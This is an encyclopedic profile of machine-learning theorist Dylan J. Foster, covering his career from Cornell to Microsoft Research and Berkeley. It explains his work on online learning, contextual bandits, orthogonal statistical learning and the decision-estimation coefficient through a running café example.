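# Dylan J. Foster: from learning theory at Cornell to language models at Microsoft Research

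## Career, employers and collaborators

Dylan J. Foster is a machine-learning theorist who proves theorems about how much data and computation an algorithm needs to predict or act well. His papers were mostly about prediction at first and later about decisions. Since 2024, many have been about training language models. He is a principal researcher at Microsoft Research. According to his staff profile, he belongs to the New York City laboratory but works out of the New England office. On 14 October 2026, he announced that he will join the University of California, Berkeley, as an assistant professor in January 2027.

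### Degrees and posts

Foster took a bachelor's and a master's degree in electrical engineering at the University of Southern California in 2014, according to *Dylan Foster*, Facebook Research's note on him as one of the company's research fellows. He then moved to computer science for his doctorate at Cornell University, where Karthik Sridharan advised him. Sridharan had already written lecture notes on sequential prediction with Alexander Rakhlin, then at the University of Pennsylvania, and Foster wrote his first paper with both of them. *Adaptive Online Learning* (Foster, Rakhlin and Sridharan, August 2015) examined which performance guarantees a prediction algorithm could achieve. Foster continued working on the subject through his doctorate. His thesis is *Adaptive Learning: Algorithms and Complexity*, which the computer-science bibliography dblp dates to 2019 in its entry *Dylan J.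 Foster*.

As a student, Foster received an NDSEG graduate fellowship from the US Department of Defense and a 2018 fellowship from Facebook. Facebook described him as working on theory for settings where the data are too large to fit in memory, with projects in deep learning, online learning and bandits.

He also interned at Microsoft Research. The paper from that internship, *Practical Contextual Bandits with Regression Oracles* (2018), was his first with "bandits" in the title. It addresses the problem a news portal faces when it must pick articles for each visitor and learns only whether the visitor clicked. Three of his four co-authors, Alekh Agarwal, Miroslav Dudík and Robert Schapire, worked at Microsoft. In hindsight the internship looks like a turning point in his career, since he later returned to both the topic and the employer. At the time he was known for learning theory more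 broadly, and the Conference on Learning Theory (COLT), the field's main annual meeting, gave him student-paper awards in 2018 and 2019 and its best-paper award in 2019.

After Cornell, Foster became a postdoctoral fellow at the MIT Institute for Foundations of Data Science. Rakhlin had moved to MIT by then, and the two published together steadily on decision making. In March 2021, while still a postdoc, Foster gave a talk with the same title at two universities. The announcements, UChicago CS's *Bridging Learning and Decision Making* (2021) and Georgia Tech's *SCS Seminar Talk* (2021), share an abstract. Its central question is whether decision making can become "as easy as machine learning".

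By 28 January 2022 he had moved to Microsoft Research. The Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley listed that affiliation for the tutorial he gave there that day, *Reinforcement Learning (Part I)* (Foster, 2022). According to the *Tutorials, Workshops, and Service* page of his website, he also helped to organise a semester-long programme at the institute that spring, with Constantinos Daskalakis, Michael Jordan, Christos Papadimitriou and others, and a further workshop in May.

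Foster has taught throughout his years at an industrial laboratory. He and Rakhlin gave a tutorial at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2022, and they taught a graduate course at MIT. The autumn 2023 edition, *Statistical Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making* (MIT, 2023), progressed from basic prediction to problems with many steps. They posted the lecture notes in December 2023 and have since revised them into a monograph of more than 200 pages, *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023). *Course Information*, the web page for another lecturer's reinforcement-learning course, lists the notes as a resource alongside the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto. Foster also drew on this material for an invited lecture to the Applied Probability Society in October 2024.

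Foster has served on COLT's senior programme committee since 2020. His term on the board of the Association for Computational Learning, which runs the conference, is from 2025 to 2028.

The Berkeley post is in two fields, statistics and EECS (electrical engineering and computer sciences). Foster's Bluesky profile, as reproduced by the app Flashes, describes him as "Incoming Assistant Professor in EECS and Statistics at UC Berkeley" and still lists his Microsoft title. The latest version of the monograph gives Berkeley as his affiliation, with an MIT e-mail address, but as of December 2026 he has not started at Berkeley.

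### The people he writes with

Theory papers usually have few authors, and Foster often writes with the same people from one year to the next. The dblp database lists 62 of his conference papers up to the summer of 2025. Sridharan co-wrote 13 of them, nearly all from before 2021.

Rakhlin, now a professor at MIT, co-wrote 16 of the papers. He has worked with Foster since that first paper of 2015, longer than any other collaborator except Sridharan, and together he and Foster built most of Foster's general theory of decision making.

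Akshay Krishnamurthy appears on 17 of Foster's papers, more than anyone else discussed here. He lists his position as senior principal research manager at Microsoft Research in New York City, the same laboratory as Foster. They first published together in June 2018, on contextual bandits, while Foster was still at Cornell.

Foster began working with the other three collaborators later, and the subject of their joint work began to shift toward language models. Tengyang Xie first wrote with Foster in 2022, on learning from feedback that carries no explicit reward. Two years later Xie was first author of their paper on exploration in training language models from human preferences. Adam Block first worked with Foster in 2023, on exploration in large decision problems, and soon afterwards they were studying why small errors grow when a model takes its own output as input. Audrey Huang's first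 paper with Foster, from July 2024, was about language models, and by mid-2025 she was first author of three of their joint conference papers.

Foster has also organised workshops with Block, Huang and Krishnamurthy. In July 2025 the four of them and two colleagues ran a COLT workshop on the foundations of post-training, the later stage of building a language model. That December the four helped organise a workshop on reasoning in language models at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences.

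### The ideas behind the work

Most of what Foster studies can be explained with the example of a café owner who guesses each morning how many croissants her customers will want, and finds out each evening how many they wanted. This is *online learning*, which means predicting in rounds and seeing the outcome after each guess. ("Online" does not refer to the internet.) The theory assumes unusually little, so its results have to hold whether demand follows the weather, a rival's discounts or no pattern at all.

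With no assumptions, nobody can promise that the guesses will be good. If demand is chaotic, every forecaster does badly. Theorists therefore measure *regret*, which compares the learner with the best fixed rule in some chosen set of rules F:

regret = Σₜ ℓ(ŷₜ, yₜ) − min over f in F of Σₜ ℓ(f(xₜ), yₜ)

Here xₜ is what the owner knows on morning t, ŷₜ is her guess, yₜ is the true demand, and ℓ is the penalty for a miss. Suppose her guesses are off by a total of 620 croissants over 100 mornings. The best simple rule she could have followed, "40 on weekdays, 60 at weekends", would have been off by 500. Her regret is the difference, 120 croissants, or 1.2 a day. A good algorithm keeps regret growing more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret per round shrinks towards zero, even though the best rule isn't known in advance.

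In the croissant problem, the owner sees the true demand whatever she guessed. Suppose she now suggests one drink to each customer who walks in. She can see the hour, the weather and perhaps a familiar face (the context), she names a drink (the action), and the customer buys it or does not (the reward). But she never finds out whether the customer would have bought a different drink. This problem is called a *contextual bandit*, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine, which also pays out only on the arm the player pulls. Regret is now the reward she missed by not following the best rule for matching drinks to customers.

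Missing information of this kind can leave a learner stuck with the worse choice. Suppose all customers are alike, and 70% would accept a chai and 50% a latte. The owner tries each drink once and from then on suggests whichever has the better record. There is a 15% chance (0.3 × 0.5) that the first chai fails and the first latte sells. If so, chai's success rate is zero and the latte's will always be higher, so she never offers chai again. Over the next thousand customers she loses about 200 sales. More customers do not help, because she learns nothing about chai from them. The remedy is *exploration*, which means choosing an action partly to learn from it. Some customers then get a worse suggestion than the owner could have made, and much of Foster's research is about how small this loss can be. Foster and Rakhlin contrast this with ordinary prediction from a fixed dataset, where fitting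 the data as well as possible is already close to optimal.

*Reinforcement learning* (RL) is the wider problem of learning to act from rewards, often over many steps whose effects add up. Today's suggestion may determine whether a customer returns tomorrow and what she is willing to try when she does. If she becomes a regular, the owner has to work out which of many earlier suggestions led to it. Exploring is also harder, because choosing at random, which is tolerable in a bandit problem, can be hopeless in RL. If a newcomer becomes a regular only after one particular run of ten suggestions, with two drinks to choose from each time, an owner who tosses a coin at every visit will hit on that run with one newcomer in 1,024, and each further step halves the odds.

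Suppose the café puts a language model on its website to answer customers' questions. Its developers built the model in two phases. In *pre-training*, it learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting *base model* continues text plausibly, but given a question about nut allergies, it may well continue with three more questions, as a web forum would. *Post-training* then shapes the model's behaviour, for instance so that it gives an answer. One common form is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people read two answers to the same question and mark the better one. In the standard recipe, developers fit a second model to these judgements so that it can score new answers, and then use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring answers more likely.

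Training a language model with rewards raises problems familiar to someone with Foster's background. The model chooses its answer one token at a time and often receives a score only at the end. It also learns only from the answers it writes, so it will almost never be rewarded for a good answer that it almost never produces. But a base model does not start by choosing at random, because pre-training has already made some answers far more likely than others. Foster and Rakhlin say it is unclear how much deliberate exploration still helps in that situation.

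## Learning theory at Cornell and the COLT awards

The guarantees of online learning hold whatever the café's customers do, so they have to allow for the worst case, though real demand is rarely that bad. In his doctoral work with Sridharan and Rakhlin, Foster studied how much better an algorithm can do on easy data without losing its guarantees on hard data. He and his colleagues summarized their advice as "Be cautiously optimistic" in the slides of a 2015 talk.

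### Adaptive online learning

A standard guarantee is a single number that covers every case. Suppose the owner compares herself with N rules over n mornings, and her loss on each guess is at most 1. A classic algorithm called exponential weights then keeps her regret to about √(n log N). An *adaptive* guarantee is instead a formula that depends on the data, on the rule she compares herself with, or on both. One example is √(L log N) + log N, where L is that rule's total loss. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 mornings, ignoring constant factors, the standard guarantee is about 263. If the best rule's total loss is only 100, the adaptive guarantee is about 33. If every rule does badly, L approaches n and the adaptive guarantee is close to the standard one.

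Researchers had proved many bounds of this kind one at a time. Foster and colleagues wanted a general test of whether any algorithm can achieve a proposed bound. They treat prediction as a game in which an opponent picks each situation and outcome to hurt the learner as much as possible. A bound is achievable exactly when the best possible learner can keep expected regret within it against that opponent. The value of this game is hard to calculate, so they instead replace the outcomes with coin tosses and measure how closely the rules can match the tosses by luck. The bound is achievable if, on average, even the luckiest rule stays within what the bound allows for it.

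The test recovers most of the adaptive bounds then known and yields some new ones. For instance, the owner need not decide in advance how complicated a rule she will need, because her regret against each rule is within logarithmic factors of what she could have guaranteed had she known its complexity. She can also name a favourite rule at the start. Her regret against it is then only constant, even if she considers a thousand alternatives, and her regret against any of those stays near √(n log N).

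The test shows that an algorithm exists but does not by itself provide one that runs in reasonable time. The same difficulty arose with the first of Foster's award papers.

### The awards

Foster won three COLT awards. His paper on logistic regression won a best student paper award in 2018. In 2019, a paper he wrote with Vasilis Syrgkanis won the best paper award, and another, on optimisation, won a best student paper award. COLT named two best student papers in each of those years. The student award is reserved for papers whose main contributors were full-time students at submission.

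He has no further awards on the later lists that name winners. He is not on the 2021 *Paper Awards* list, and neither of the two best papers in the 2024 *Paper Awards* is his. The 2020 student award went to Matthew Brennan, according to MIT's *Matthew Brennan wins Best Student Paper Award at COLT2020* (2020).

### Logistic regression and improper learning

Logistic regression is a standard way to predict yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether the next customer will order a hot drink. It multiplies each known fact about the customer by a weight, adds the results into a score s, and turns the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)). The penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability the learner gave to what happened, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. Theorists cap the norm, or size, of the weight vector at a number B, which also caps confidence. At B = 10, with the vector of facts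 scaled to length one, the most extreme forecast still gives the other outcome a probability of about 1 in 22,000, because e^10 is about 22,000.

A *proper* learner picks one set of weights before each customer arrives and forecasts with it. The two main proper methods have regret of about B√n (online gradient descent) and d·e^B·log n (Online Newton Step), where d is the number of facts. The second grows far more slowly with the number of customers, but exponentially with B. The Newton method learns fast by exploiting the curvature of the penalty, but the penalty is almost a straight line when a forecast is confidently wrong. Two researchers asked at COLT 2012 whether a better method could avoid this exponential growth. Elad Hazan and colleagues showed in 2014 that no proper method can, because some sequences force regret of order √n once B is of the order of log n.

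Foster, Kale and colleagues (2018), in *Logistic Regression*, avoided this result by using an *improper* learner, which may look at the customer first and then forecast any probability. Their learner forecasts an average of the probabilities given by all allowed sets of weights. Each set's share of the average is proportional to e^(−its total penalty so far).

The average can produce forecasts that no single set of weights can. Let x be how much colder than usual the morning is, from −1 to 1. One rule gives x a weight of 10, which puts the chance of a hot drink near 100% on cold mornings. Another gives it −10, which puts the chance near zero. If the first rule has a two-thirds share, the average forecasts 67% at x = 1 and still 66% at x = 0.5, because both rules' forecasts are still extreme there. A single weight that gave 67% at x = 1 would have to give 59% at x = 0.5, because its score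 halves when x does.

It takes only a few lines to see why e^B disappears. The penalty is −log p, so e^(−penalty) is just p, and averaging probabilities fits the penalty exactly. (Foster and colleagues express this by saying that the loss is "1-mixable".) Start with N rules, and let W be the sum over all of them of e^(−total penalty so far), which equals N at the start. In each round the mixture's own penalty is log W before the outcome minus log W after it. When we add up the rounds, everything in between cancels:

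mixture's total penalty = log N − log Σ e^(−L_f) ≤ log N + L_best

L_f is the final total penalty of rule f, and L_best is the smallest of these totals. Regret is therefore at most log N, whatever B is. There are infinitely many sets of weights, but only about (Bn)^d of them differ enough to matter, and the logarithm of that number is d log(Bn). Foster and colleagues prove a bound of this order.

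With one fact per customer, a million customers and B = 10, and ignoring constants, the Newton bound is about 300,000, the gradient-descent bound is 10,000 and the mixture's bound is about 16. The cap on the weights multiplies the Newton bound by 22,000 but adds only ln 10, or about 2.3, to the mixture's bound. Foster and his colleagues also show that this logarithmic dependence is unavoidable for most values of B.

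Vladimir Vovk had published the mixing algorithm in the 1990s. Foster and colleagues point out that their version is a case of Bayesian model averaging, and that a 2005 analysis of that method by Sham Kakade and Andrew Ng already implies the same bound for yes-or-no outcomes. The field had missed that this approach avoids the 2014 impossibility result. Foster and colleagues also applied the idea to an open problem from COLT 2009, in which the learner guesses one of several categories and is told only whether the guess was right.

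The serious drawback was running time. The average runs over a continuum of weights, and a computer has to approximate it by random sampling. Foster and colleagues proved that this takes polynomial time but conceded that it was "not a practical algorithm". In *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020), Jézéquel, Gaillard and Rudi put the running time on the order of B⁶n¹²(Bn + d)¹². For 100 customers, ten facts and B = 10, that is roughly 10^66 operations.

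Their own algorithm, AIOLI, needs about nd² + n log n operations, or some 10,000 in the same example. It replaces the past penalties with quadratic approximations, which are quick to minimise. Before forecasting for a new customer, it also adds the penalties for a "yes" and a "no" from that customer, which makes the forecast less overconfident. The weights now depend on the customer, so the method is improper. However, its regret is of order dB log(Bn), about B times the mixture's, or ten times at B = 10. Jézéquel and colleagues left open whether their algorithm could match the mixture's bound. For most purposes the faster computation seems worth the larger regret, and AIOLI answers much of the objection.

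Another limitation of improper methods is that they do not necessarily produce an estimate of the true weights, as *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) notes. They may predict what the next customer will order without showing the owner how much the cold matters.

### Treatment effects and nuisance parameters

The best paper of 2019 is also about making good predictions rather than finding the true parameters, but its subject is cause and effect. Suppose the owner gave vouchers to some customers last year and wants to know how much a voucher raises spending, and for whom. She can't simply compare customers who got one with those who didn't, because she mostly gave them to regulars, who spend more anyway. To correct for this, she has to estimate each customer's expected spending and how likely each was to get a voucher. Statisticians call such quantities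 *nuisance parameters* because she needs them only to estimate the voucher's effect. In *Statistical Learning with a Nuisance Component*, Foster and Syrgkanis asked when errors in these estimates spoil the final answer. The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2023 as *Orthogonal Statistical Learning* (Foster and Syrgkanis, 2019).

Their procedure splits the records in two. On the first half, the owner uses any machine-learning method she likes to estimate expected spending m and the probability of a voucher e. On the second half, she looks for the effect θ that minimises the average of

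(Y − m − (T − e)·θ)²

where Y is what the customer spent and T is 1 if the customer got a voucher and 0 otherwise. In other words, she explains surprises in spending by surprises in who got a voucher. *Sample splitting* ensures that the errors in m and e have nothing to do with chance quirks in the second half.

This formula has a property called *Neyman orthogonality*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The slope of the average penalty with respect to θ is zero at the true effect, and to a first approximation it stays zero when m and e are slightly wrong, so these errors hardly move the minimum.

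The algebra is short if the effect is the same for everyone. Let a be the error in m, b the error in e, and v the difference between T and the true probability of a voucher. With plenty of data in the second half,

estimated effect − θ = (E[ab] − θ·E[b²]) / (E[v²] + E[b²])

where E means the average over customers. Every term on top is a product of two errors. If both errors are about 0.1, the products are about 0.01, and so is the order of the mistake in the effect, provided that the effect is not huge and the vouchers were not too predictable. A cruder method would estimate only what customers spend without a voucher, subtract that, and credit the voucher with the rest. If that baseline is 0.1 too high, the effect comes out a full 0.1 too low.

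This helps because nuisance parameters are often hard to estimate. With 10,000 customers, chance alone leaves an error of about 1/√10,000 = 0.01 in the estimated effect. A nuisance error of 0.1 adds an error of the same order, so the owner does nearly as well as if she had known m and e exactly. In general, nuisance errors that shrink like n^(−1/4) are good enough when the target is simple.

Foster and Syrgkanis state their theorems in terms of *excess risk*, which is how much worse the learned rule performs than the best rule in its class, judged with the true nuisance values. For estimating effects, excess risk behaves like the square of the error in the effect, so a nuisance error of 0.1 contributes about 0.0001. If the owner instead wants to decide who should get a voucher, excess risk is the money she loses through bad decisions, and the same nuisance error contributes about 0.01.

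Econometricians led by Victor Chernozhukov had already combined sample splitting with orthogonality, which they called "double" or "debiased" machine learning. They mostly wanted a confidence interval for one or a few numbers. Foster and Syrgkanis give up the confidence interval to allow almost any target, including a neural network that predicts a different effect for each customer. Their guarantee holds even if no rule in the chosen class is exactly right.

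It still depends on assumptions that data can't always support. If every regular got a voucher, there is no way to tell from the records what regulars would have spent without one. It also requires that nothing unrecorded influenced both who got a voucher and how much they spent. Finally, the penalty must be orthogonal. Foster and Syrgkanis show how to make many other penalties orthogonal, but this usually adds another nuisance parameter to estimate.

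Other researchers have since used the framework. *GDR-learners* (2025) uses its definitions for models that generate the possible outcomes of a treatment, and *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) applies it to evaluating agents. *Stochastic Gradients under Nuisances* (2025) extends the analysis to algorithms that update after each example. These algorithms can work without orthogonality, but errors in the nuisance then harm the results more.

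### Making the gradient small

Foster's other award paper of 2019 is about optimisation, the search for parameters that make a model's average loss small. If we picture the loss as a landscape, the usual aim when it is convex, or bowl-shaped, is to get close to the lowest height. Many landscapes are not convex, and getting near the lowest point is then usually intractable, so theorists settle for a place where the ground is almost level, meaning that the gradient (the slope in the steepest direction) is at most some small ε. In *The Complexity of Making the Gradient Small in Stochastic Convex Optimization*, Foster, Sekhari and colleagues (2019) asked how many random examples it takes to find such a place, which was unclear even for convex landscapes.

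Low ground need not be level. The function |x| has a slope of 1 or −1 everywhere except at its exact minimum, so a point can be a hair above the bottom and still be steep. The answer should therefore depend on smoothness, measured by a number H that limits how quickly the slope can change. It turns out to depend on H very differently according to what the learner gets from each example. Write R for the distance from the starting point to the minimum and σ² for the variance of the noise in the gradients. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples needed is:

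- √(HR/ε) + σ²/ε², if each example reveals only a noisy slope at the learner's current position
- σ²/ε², if each example reveals its whole loss function, as a stored data point does

Foster and colleagues prove nearly matching lower bounds for both. In the second case, H appears only inside a logarithm. If the landscape becomes a million times less smooth, the first term of the first bound grows by a factor of a thousand, but that logarithm increases by only about 14.

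The algorithms extend Zeyuan Allen-Zhu's *How To Make the Gradients Small Stochastically* (2018). Under the standard analysis, stochastic gradient descent needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ steps, or 100 million at ε = 0.01. Allen-Zhu's method reduced the part due to noise to 1/ε², or 10,000. It finds a rough minimum, adds a bowl-shaped penalty centred there, solves the new problem, and repeats, doubling the penalty's strength each time. Foster and colleagues kept this outer loop but changed the solver inside it. Using an accelerated gradient method as the solver gives the first bound. Fitting a whole batch of stored examples at each stage gives the second, though this can take more computation and requires every example's loss to be convex.

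They showed that in one dimension the learner does not need smoothness. They left open whether this is also true in two or more dimensions, and what the optimal rates are for nonconvex landscapes.

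## Work at MIT and Microsoft on exploration in decision making

At MIT, Foster returned to the contextual bandit, the subject of his Microsoft internship, in which the café owner learns only about the drink she suggested. He and Rakhlin argued that adding a short rule for choosing at random turns a method that predicts rewards well into one that explores well. They proved this first for problems with a few actions. Foster then spent several years, at MIT and later at Microsoft, extending the idea to much more general decisions.

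### Exploring with a regression method

Some earlier general-purpose algorithms had to solve a classification problem that is intractable even for simple classes of rules. The algorithm from Foster's internship instead used an optimistic strategy called UCB (upper confidence bound), which suggests the drink that could have the highest reward given the data so far. It usually beat the classification-based algorithms in tests, but it can do very badly when each failed suggestion rules out only one far-fetched rule, because the owner then has to work through them all.

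Foster and Rakhlin (2020), in *Beyond UCB*, proposed an algorithm called SquareCB that avoids both problems. It does the following for each customer:

1. A regression method, which can be anything from a linear formula to a neural network, predicts the chance of a sale for each of K drinks.
2. SquareCB picks out the drink with the highest prediction and measures how far each of the others falls short of it. This shortfall is the gap.
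3. Each of the other drinks gets probability 1/(K + γ × gap), and the favourite gets whatever probability remains.
4. SquareCB draws a drink at random with these probabilities and passes the result to the regression method.

Suppose three drinks have predictions of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and γ is 10. The second and third drinks trail the favourite by 0.2 and 0.5, so the second gets probability 1/(3 + 2) = 0.2, the third gets 1/(3 + 5) = 0.125, and the favourite gets the remaining 0.675. At γ = 100, the favourite would get about 0.94. This rule, called *inverse gap weighting*, would also keep the owner from giving up on chai after one failure. With two drinks and γ = 10, she would still offer chai to one customer in twelve, even if its success rate so far were zero and the latte's were 100%.

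If the predictions are right, exploring loses few sales. Offering a drink with gap g loses an average of g/(K + γg) sales per customer, which is less than 1/γ however bad the drink looks.

If the predictions are wrong, the rule makes sure that the owner finds out. Suppose the best drink is not her favourite. Let e be the amount by which she underrates it, g its predicted gap and p its probability. It then beats what she expects from her favourite by e − g. Basic algebra gives e ≤ (γ/4)·p·e² + 1/(γp), and since 1/p = K + γg, the last term equals K/γ + g. The g cancels, which leaves

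e − g ≤ (γ/4)·p·e² + K/γ

The product p·e² is this drink's share of the average squared prediction error. Foster and Rakhlin add similar bounds for the other drinks and get

regret per customer ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × average squared prediction error

This holds for any predictions and any true sales rates, so the owner loses many sales only if her regression method also makes visible mistakes. With the best choice of γ, total regret over T customers is of order √(K·T·R), where R is the regression method's own regret. For N candidate rules, R is at most about 2 log N. With three drinks, 10,000 customers and 1,000 rules, this is about 455 lost sales, ignoring constants. A simpler method, ε-greedy, offers a fixed share of customers a drink chosen at random. The corresponding figure for ε-greedy is about 1,275, because it keeps offering drinks that are clearly bad.

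Naoki Abe and Philip Long devised the weighting rule in 1999 for linear predictions. Foster and Rakhlin, who say that later researchers seem to have forgotten it, recognized that it works with any regression method that has low regret.

The guarantee assumes that one of the candidate rules predicts the true average reward, a condition called *realisability*. If the best rule is off by up to ε, the owner may face a further loss of order ε√K per customer, which more data will not remove. SquareCB also gains little when one drink is clearly the best for every customer, whereas UCB can then have regret that grows only logarithmically with T. Foster and Rakhlin proved that, for some sets of about √T rules, any algorithm has regret of order √T even though the better of two drinks leads by 0.25 for every customer, so logarithmic regret requires extra structure in the rules.

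SquareCB needs a regression method that can handle data arriving in any order. Foster and Alexander Rakhlin left open whether a method that fits a fixed batch of data would be enough. David Simchi-Levi and Yunzong Xu showed that it would, provided that the customers are drawn independently from one population. Their version, FALCON, refits its predictions at longer and longer intervals.

In 2020 Foster and Rakhlin knew of no large-scale deployment of a general-purpose algorithm with optimal guarantees. Their monograph now lists several deployments of SquareCB. The algorithm comes with Vowpal Wabbit, the software behind Microsoft's Azure Personalizer, and with Meta's Pearl library. Foster and Rakhlin also cite documented uses of SquareCB or its weighting rule at Uber, Adyen and Expedia.

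### The decision-estimation coefficient

SquareCB treats the drinks as unrelated, so its regret grows with √K. This wastes information when the owner is setting a price, because sales at £3.10 are good evidence about sales at £3.20. But a small set of possibilities does not guarantee fast learning. Suppose one drink out of A always sells and the rest sell half the time. There are only A possible situations, and log A is small, but she may still have to try most of the drinks to find the one that always sells. A general theory therefore has to measure how much each decision reveals about the others.

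Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, proposed such a measure, the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC):

dec_γ(ℳ, M̄) = min over p, max over M in ℳ, of E[ f_M(π_M) − f_M(π) − γ·D²(M(π), M̄(π)) ]

- ℳ is the set of models that the owner considers possible. A model M specifies the chances of every outcome, M(π), after each decision π.
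- M̄ is her current estimate of the true model.
- p is the set of probabilities with which she takes each decision, and E is the average over those probabilities.
- f_M(π) is the average reward of π if M is true, and π_M is the best decision in that case.
- D² is the squared Hellinger distance, which measures how different the outcomes of π would look under M and M̄. For a drink that sells 50% of the time under one and 60% under the other, it is about 0.01.
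- γ sets how much regret she will accept in return for information.

The formula describes a game in which the owner chooses p and an opponent then chooses the true model. The opponent wants her to lose many sales while everything she sees still fits her estimate. If the DEC is small, she can randomise so that large losses always come with evidence that her estimate is wrong.

This leads directly to an algorithm, *Estimation-to-Decisions* (E2D). In each round it estimates the model from past data, solves the game to find p, and draws a decision. Inverse gap weighting plays the same role for a short list of unrelated actions. By the definition of the DEC, regret in any round is at most dec_γ plus γ times the estimation error. Write dec_γ for the worst case over M̄. With N possible models, the errors add up to about log N, so up to constants and logarithms of T:

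- E2D has regret of at most the minimum over γ of max{T·dec_γ, γ·log N}
- every algorithm has regret of at least the maximum over γ of min{T·dec_γ, γ} on some model, where dec_γ now counts only models close to M̄

The lower bound needs this restriction because, for some sets of models, the full DEC would overstate the unavoidable regret. A refined version of E2D has an upper bound that also considers only models close to M̄. The proof of the lower bound shows that an algorithm must incur regret to get the information that distinguishes M̄ from the worst alternative.

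Suppose there are A unrelated drinks, each of which sells half the time under M̄, and the opponent secretly raises one drink's rate by Δ. The owner offers that drink to about one in every A customers, so per customer she loses about Δ and gains only about Δ²/A of evidence. This makes the DEC roughly Δ − γΔ²/A, which the opponent maximizes by choosing Δ = A/(2γ), giving A/(4γ). The lower bound on regret is then of order √(AT), the known optimal rate. If the owner could see how every drink would have sold, the DEC would be of order 1/γ and the bound of order √T, regardless of the number of drinks.

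The Hellinger distance matters because rewards can carry information beyond their average. For example, if only the best drink's receipts contain a code that identifies it, she needs to try each drink only about once. A measure that compared only average sales would not capture this.

Foster and colleagues recovered many known lower bounds in this way, including some that are exponential. In one kind of reinforcement learning, the learner may need about 2^d attempts even though the best achievable future reward is a linear function of d features. With 30 features, that is more than a billion attempts. They also proved that, for sets of models that are not too hard to estimate, regret of order T^p with p below 1 is possible exactly when the DEC falls at a polynomial rate as γ grows. They compare the DEC's role to that of the VC dimension, the classic measure of how much data ordinary prediction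 requires.

### Tighter bounds and a rival measure

The 2021 bounds did not fully match. The lower bound on average regret used only models very close to M̄, which can make it far too weak. The upper bound also allowed M̄ to be a mixture of models, while the lower bound did not. In *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023) closed both gaps by replacing the penalty on information with a hard limit. Their *constrained* DEC is the regret the opponent can force using only models whose average squared distance from M̄ is at most ε². Up to logarithmic factors, optimal regret lies between T times this quantity at ε = √(1/T) and T times its value at ε = √(log N/T). With T = 10,000 rounds and N = 1,000 models, the two values of ε are 0.01 and about 0.026.

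The remaining difference, log N, comes from estimating the model, and neither bound is right in every case. For A unrelated actions, the lower bound is correct, and the best upper bound from the 2021 paper is too high by a factor of √(log A). For linear rewards with d features, the lower bound is √(dT), but the true rate is d√T, which is ten times larger at d = 100. Foster and his co-authors concluded in 2021 that resolving this difference would require measures of complexity besides the DEC.

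Other researchers have extended the coefficient. *Risk level dependent Minimax Quantile lower bounds for Interactive Statistical Decision Making* (2025) uses the constrained version to prove lower bounds on the regret a learner will exceed with a given probability, which matters when bad outcomes are a concern as well as averages.

The main older alternative to the DEC is the *eluder dimension*, which Daniel Russo and Benjamin Van Roy introduced to analyse optimism. It is the length of the longest sequence of decisions in which, at each step, some candidate rule fits all the earlier decisions but can still be wrong about the new one. If it is small, UCB has low regret. For linear rewards it is d, up to a logarithmic factor. But Foster and Rakhlin point out that it is exponential in d even for a neural network with a single neuron, and that a different algorithm can do better there. A large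 eluder dimension therefore doesn't show that a problem is hard. The DEC is better here because it also limits how well any algorithm can do.

The standard DEC bound has a weakness in reinforcement learning. Many practical methods never model how customers behave from visit to visit. They learn only a *value function*, which predicts the total future reward of each action in each situation. The standard bound depends on the number of possible models, which can be vastly larger than the number of value functions. A variant of E2D depends only on the number of value functions, but its regret grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T. Work on this problem continues, for instance in *An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025).

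### Coverage and learning from old records

If the owner can't experiment and has only last year's records, her problem is *offline* reinforcement learning. She needs *coverage*, meaning that the records contain enough of the situations and actions that a good policy would produce. She also needs a set of candidate value functions that includes the right one. The analogous conditions are enough for ordinary prediction.

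In *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021; COLT 2022), Foster, Krishnamurthy, Simchi-Levi and Xu proved that the two together are not enough here, because the amount of data any method needs can still grow with the number of possible situations, which may be enormous. One difficulty is that the value of a suggestion depends on the best choices at later visits, and the records do not show that value directly. The proof uses *over-coverage*, the paper's term for records that include or over-represent situations that actual policies would seldom or never produce. This extra data can hide the information she needs.

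For linear value functions, Foster and Krishnamurthy also found that the difference between offline and online learning can be arbitrarily large, even with a fixed number of features. An owner who can experiment may need only a few trials, while an owner who has only records may need arbitrarily many of them. This is a worst-case result and does not mean that offline learning usually fails, but any guarantee for offline learning requires further assumptions about the records or the value functions.

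Coverage seems irrelevant to an owner who can experiment, since she collects her own data. Xie, Foster and others showed otherwise in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2022). They defined *coverability* as the smallest number C for which some distribution μ over situations and actions satisfies

(probability of a situation and action under a policy) ≤ C × (their probability under μ)

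for every policy and at every step. If C is small, the learner can explore efficiently without ever knowing μ. Suppose the café's camera produces millions of different images, but only 20 underlying customer moods matter and there are three drinks. If each image belongs to one mood, C is at most 20 × 3 = 60, however many images there are.

This positive result is consistent with the offline one because it makes a stronger assumption about the value functions. The assumption, called *completeness*, is that when the owner works out today's values from any of her candidates for tomorrow's values, the result is also among her candidates. Completeness helps offline learners too, so the two papers together do not show that experimenting explains the difference between their results. Coverability also does not hold in some problems that researchers can solve by other means, and Foster and Rakhlin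 say that no known condition captures every learnable case.

### The monograph and the limits of the theory

The monograph starts with prediction and adds one difficulty at a time, moving through bandits, contexts, large sets of related decisions and finally decisions over many steps. The DEC first appears for large sets of decisions, and later chapters extend it to the general problem and prove the lower bounds. Foster and Rakhlin use this order to argue that, in decision making, how hard a problem is and how to solve it are the same question. In ordinary prediction, theorists can treat the two separately because one method works for nearly every problem. No single way of exploring works for every decision problem, so they look for a quantity that both limits what is possible and can be used to choose how to explore.

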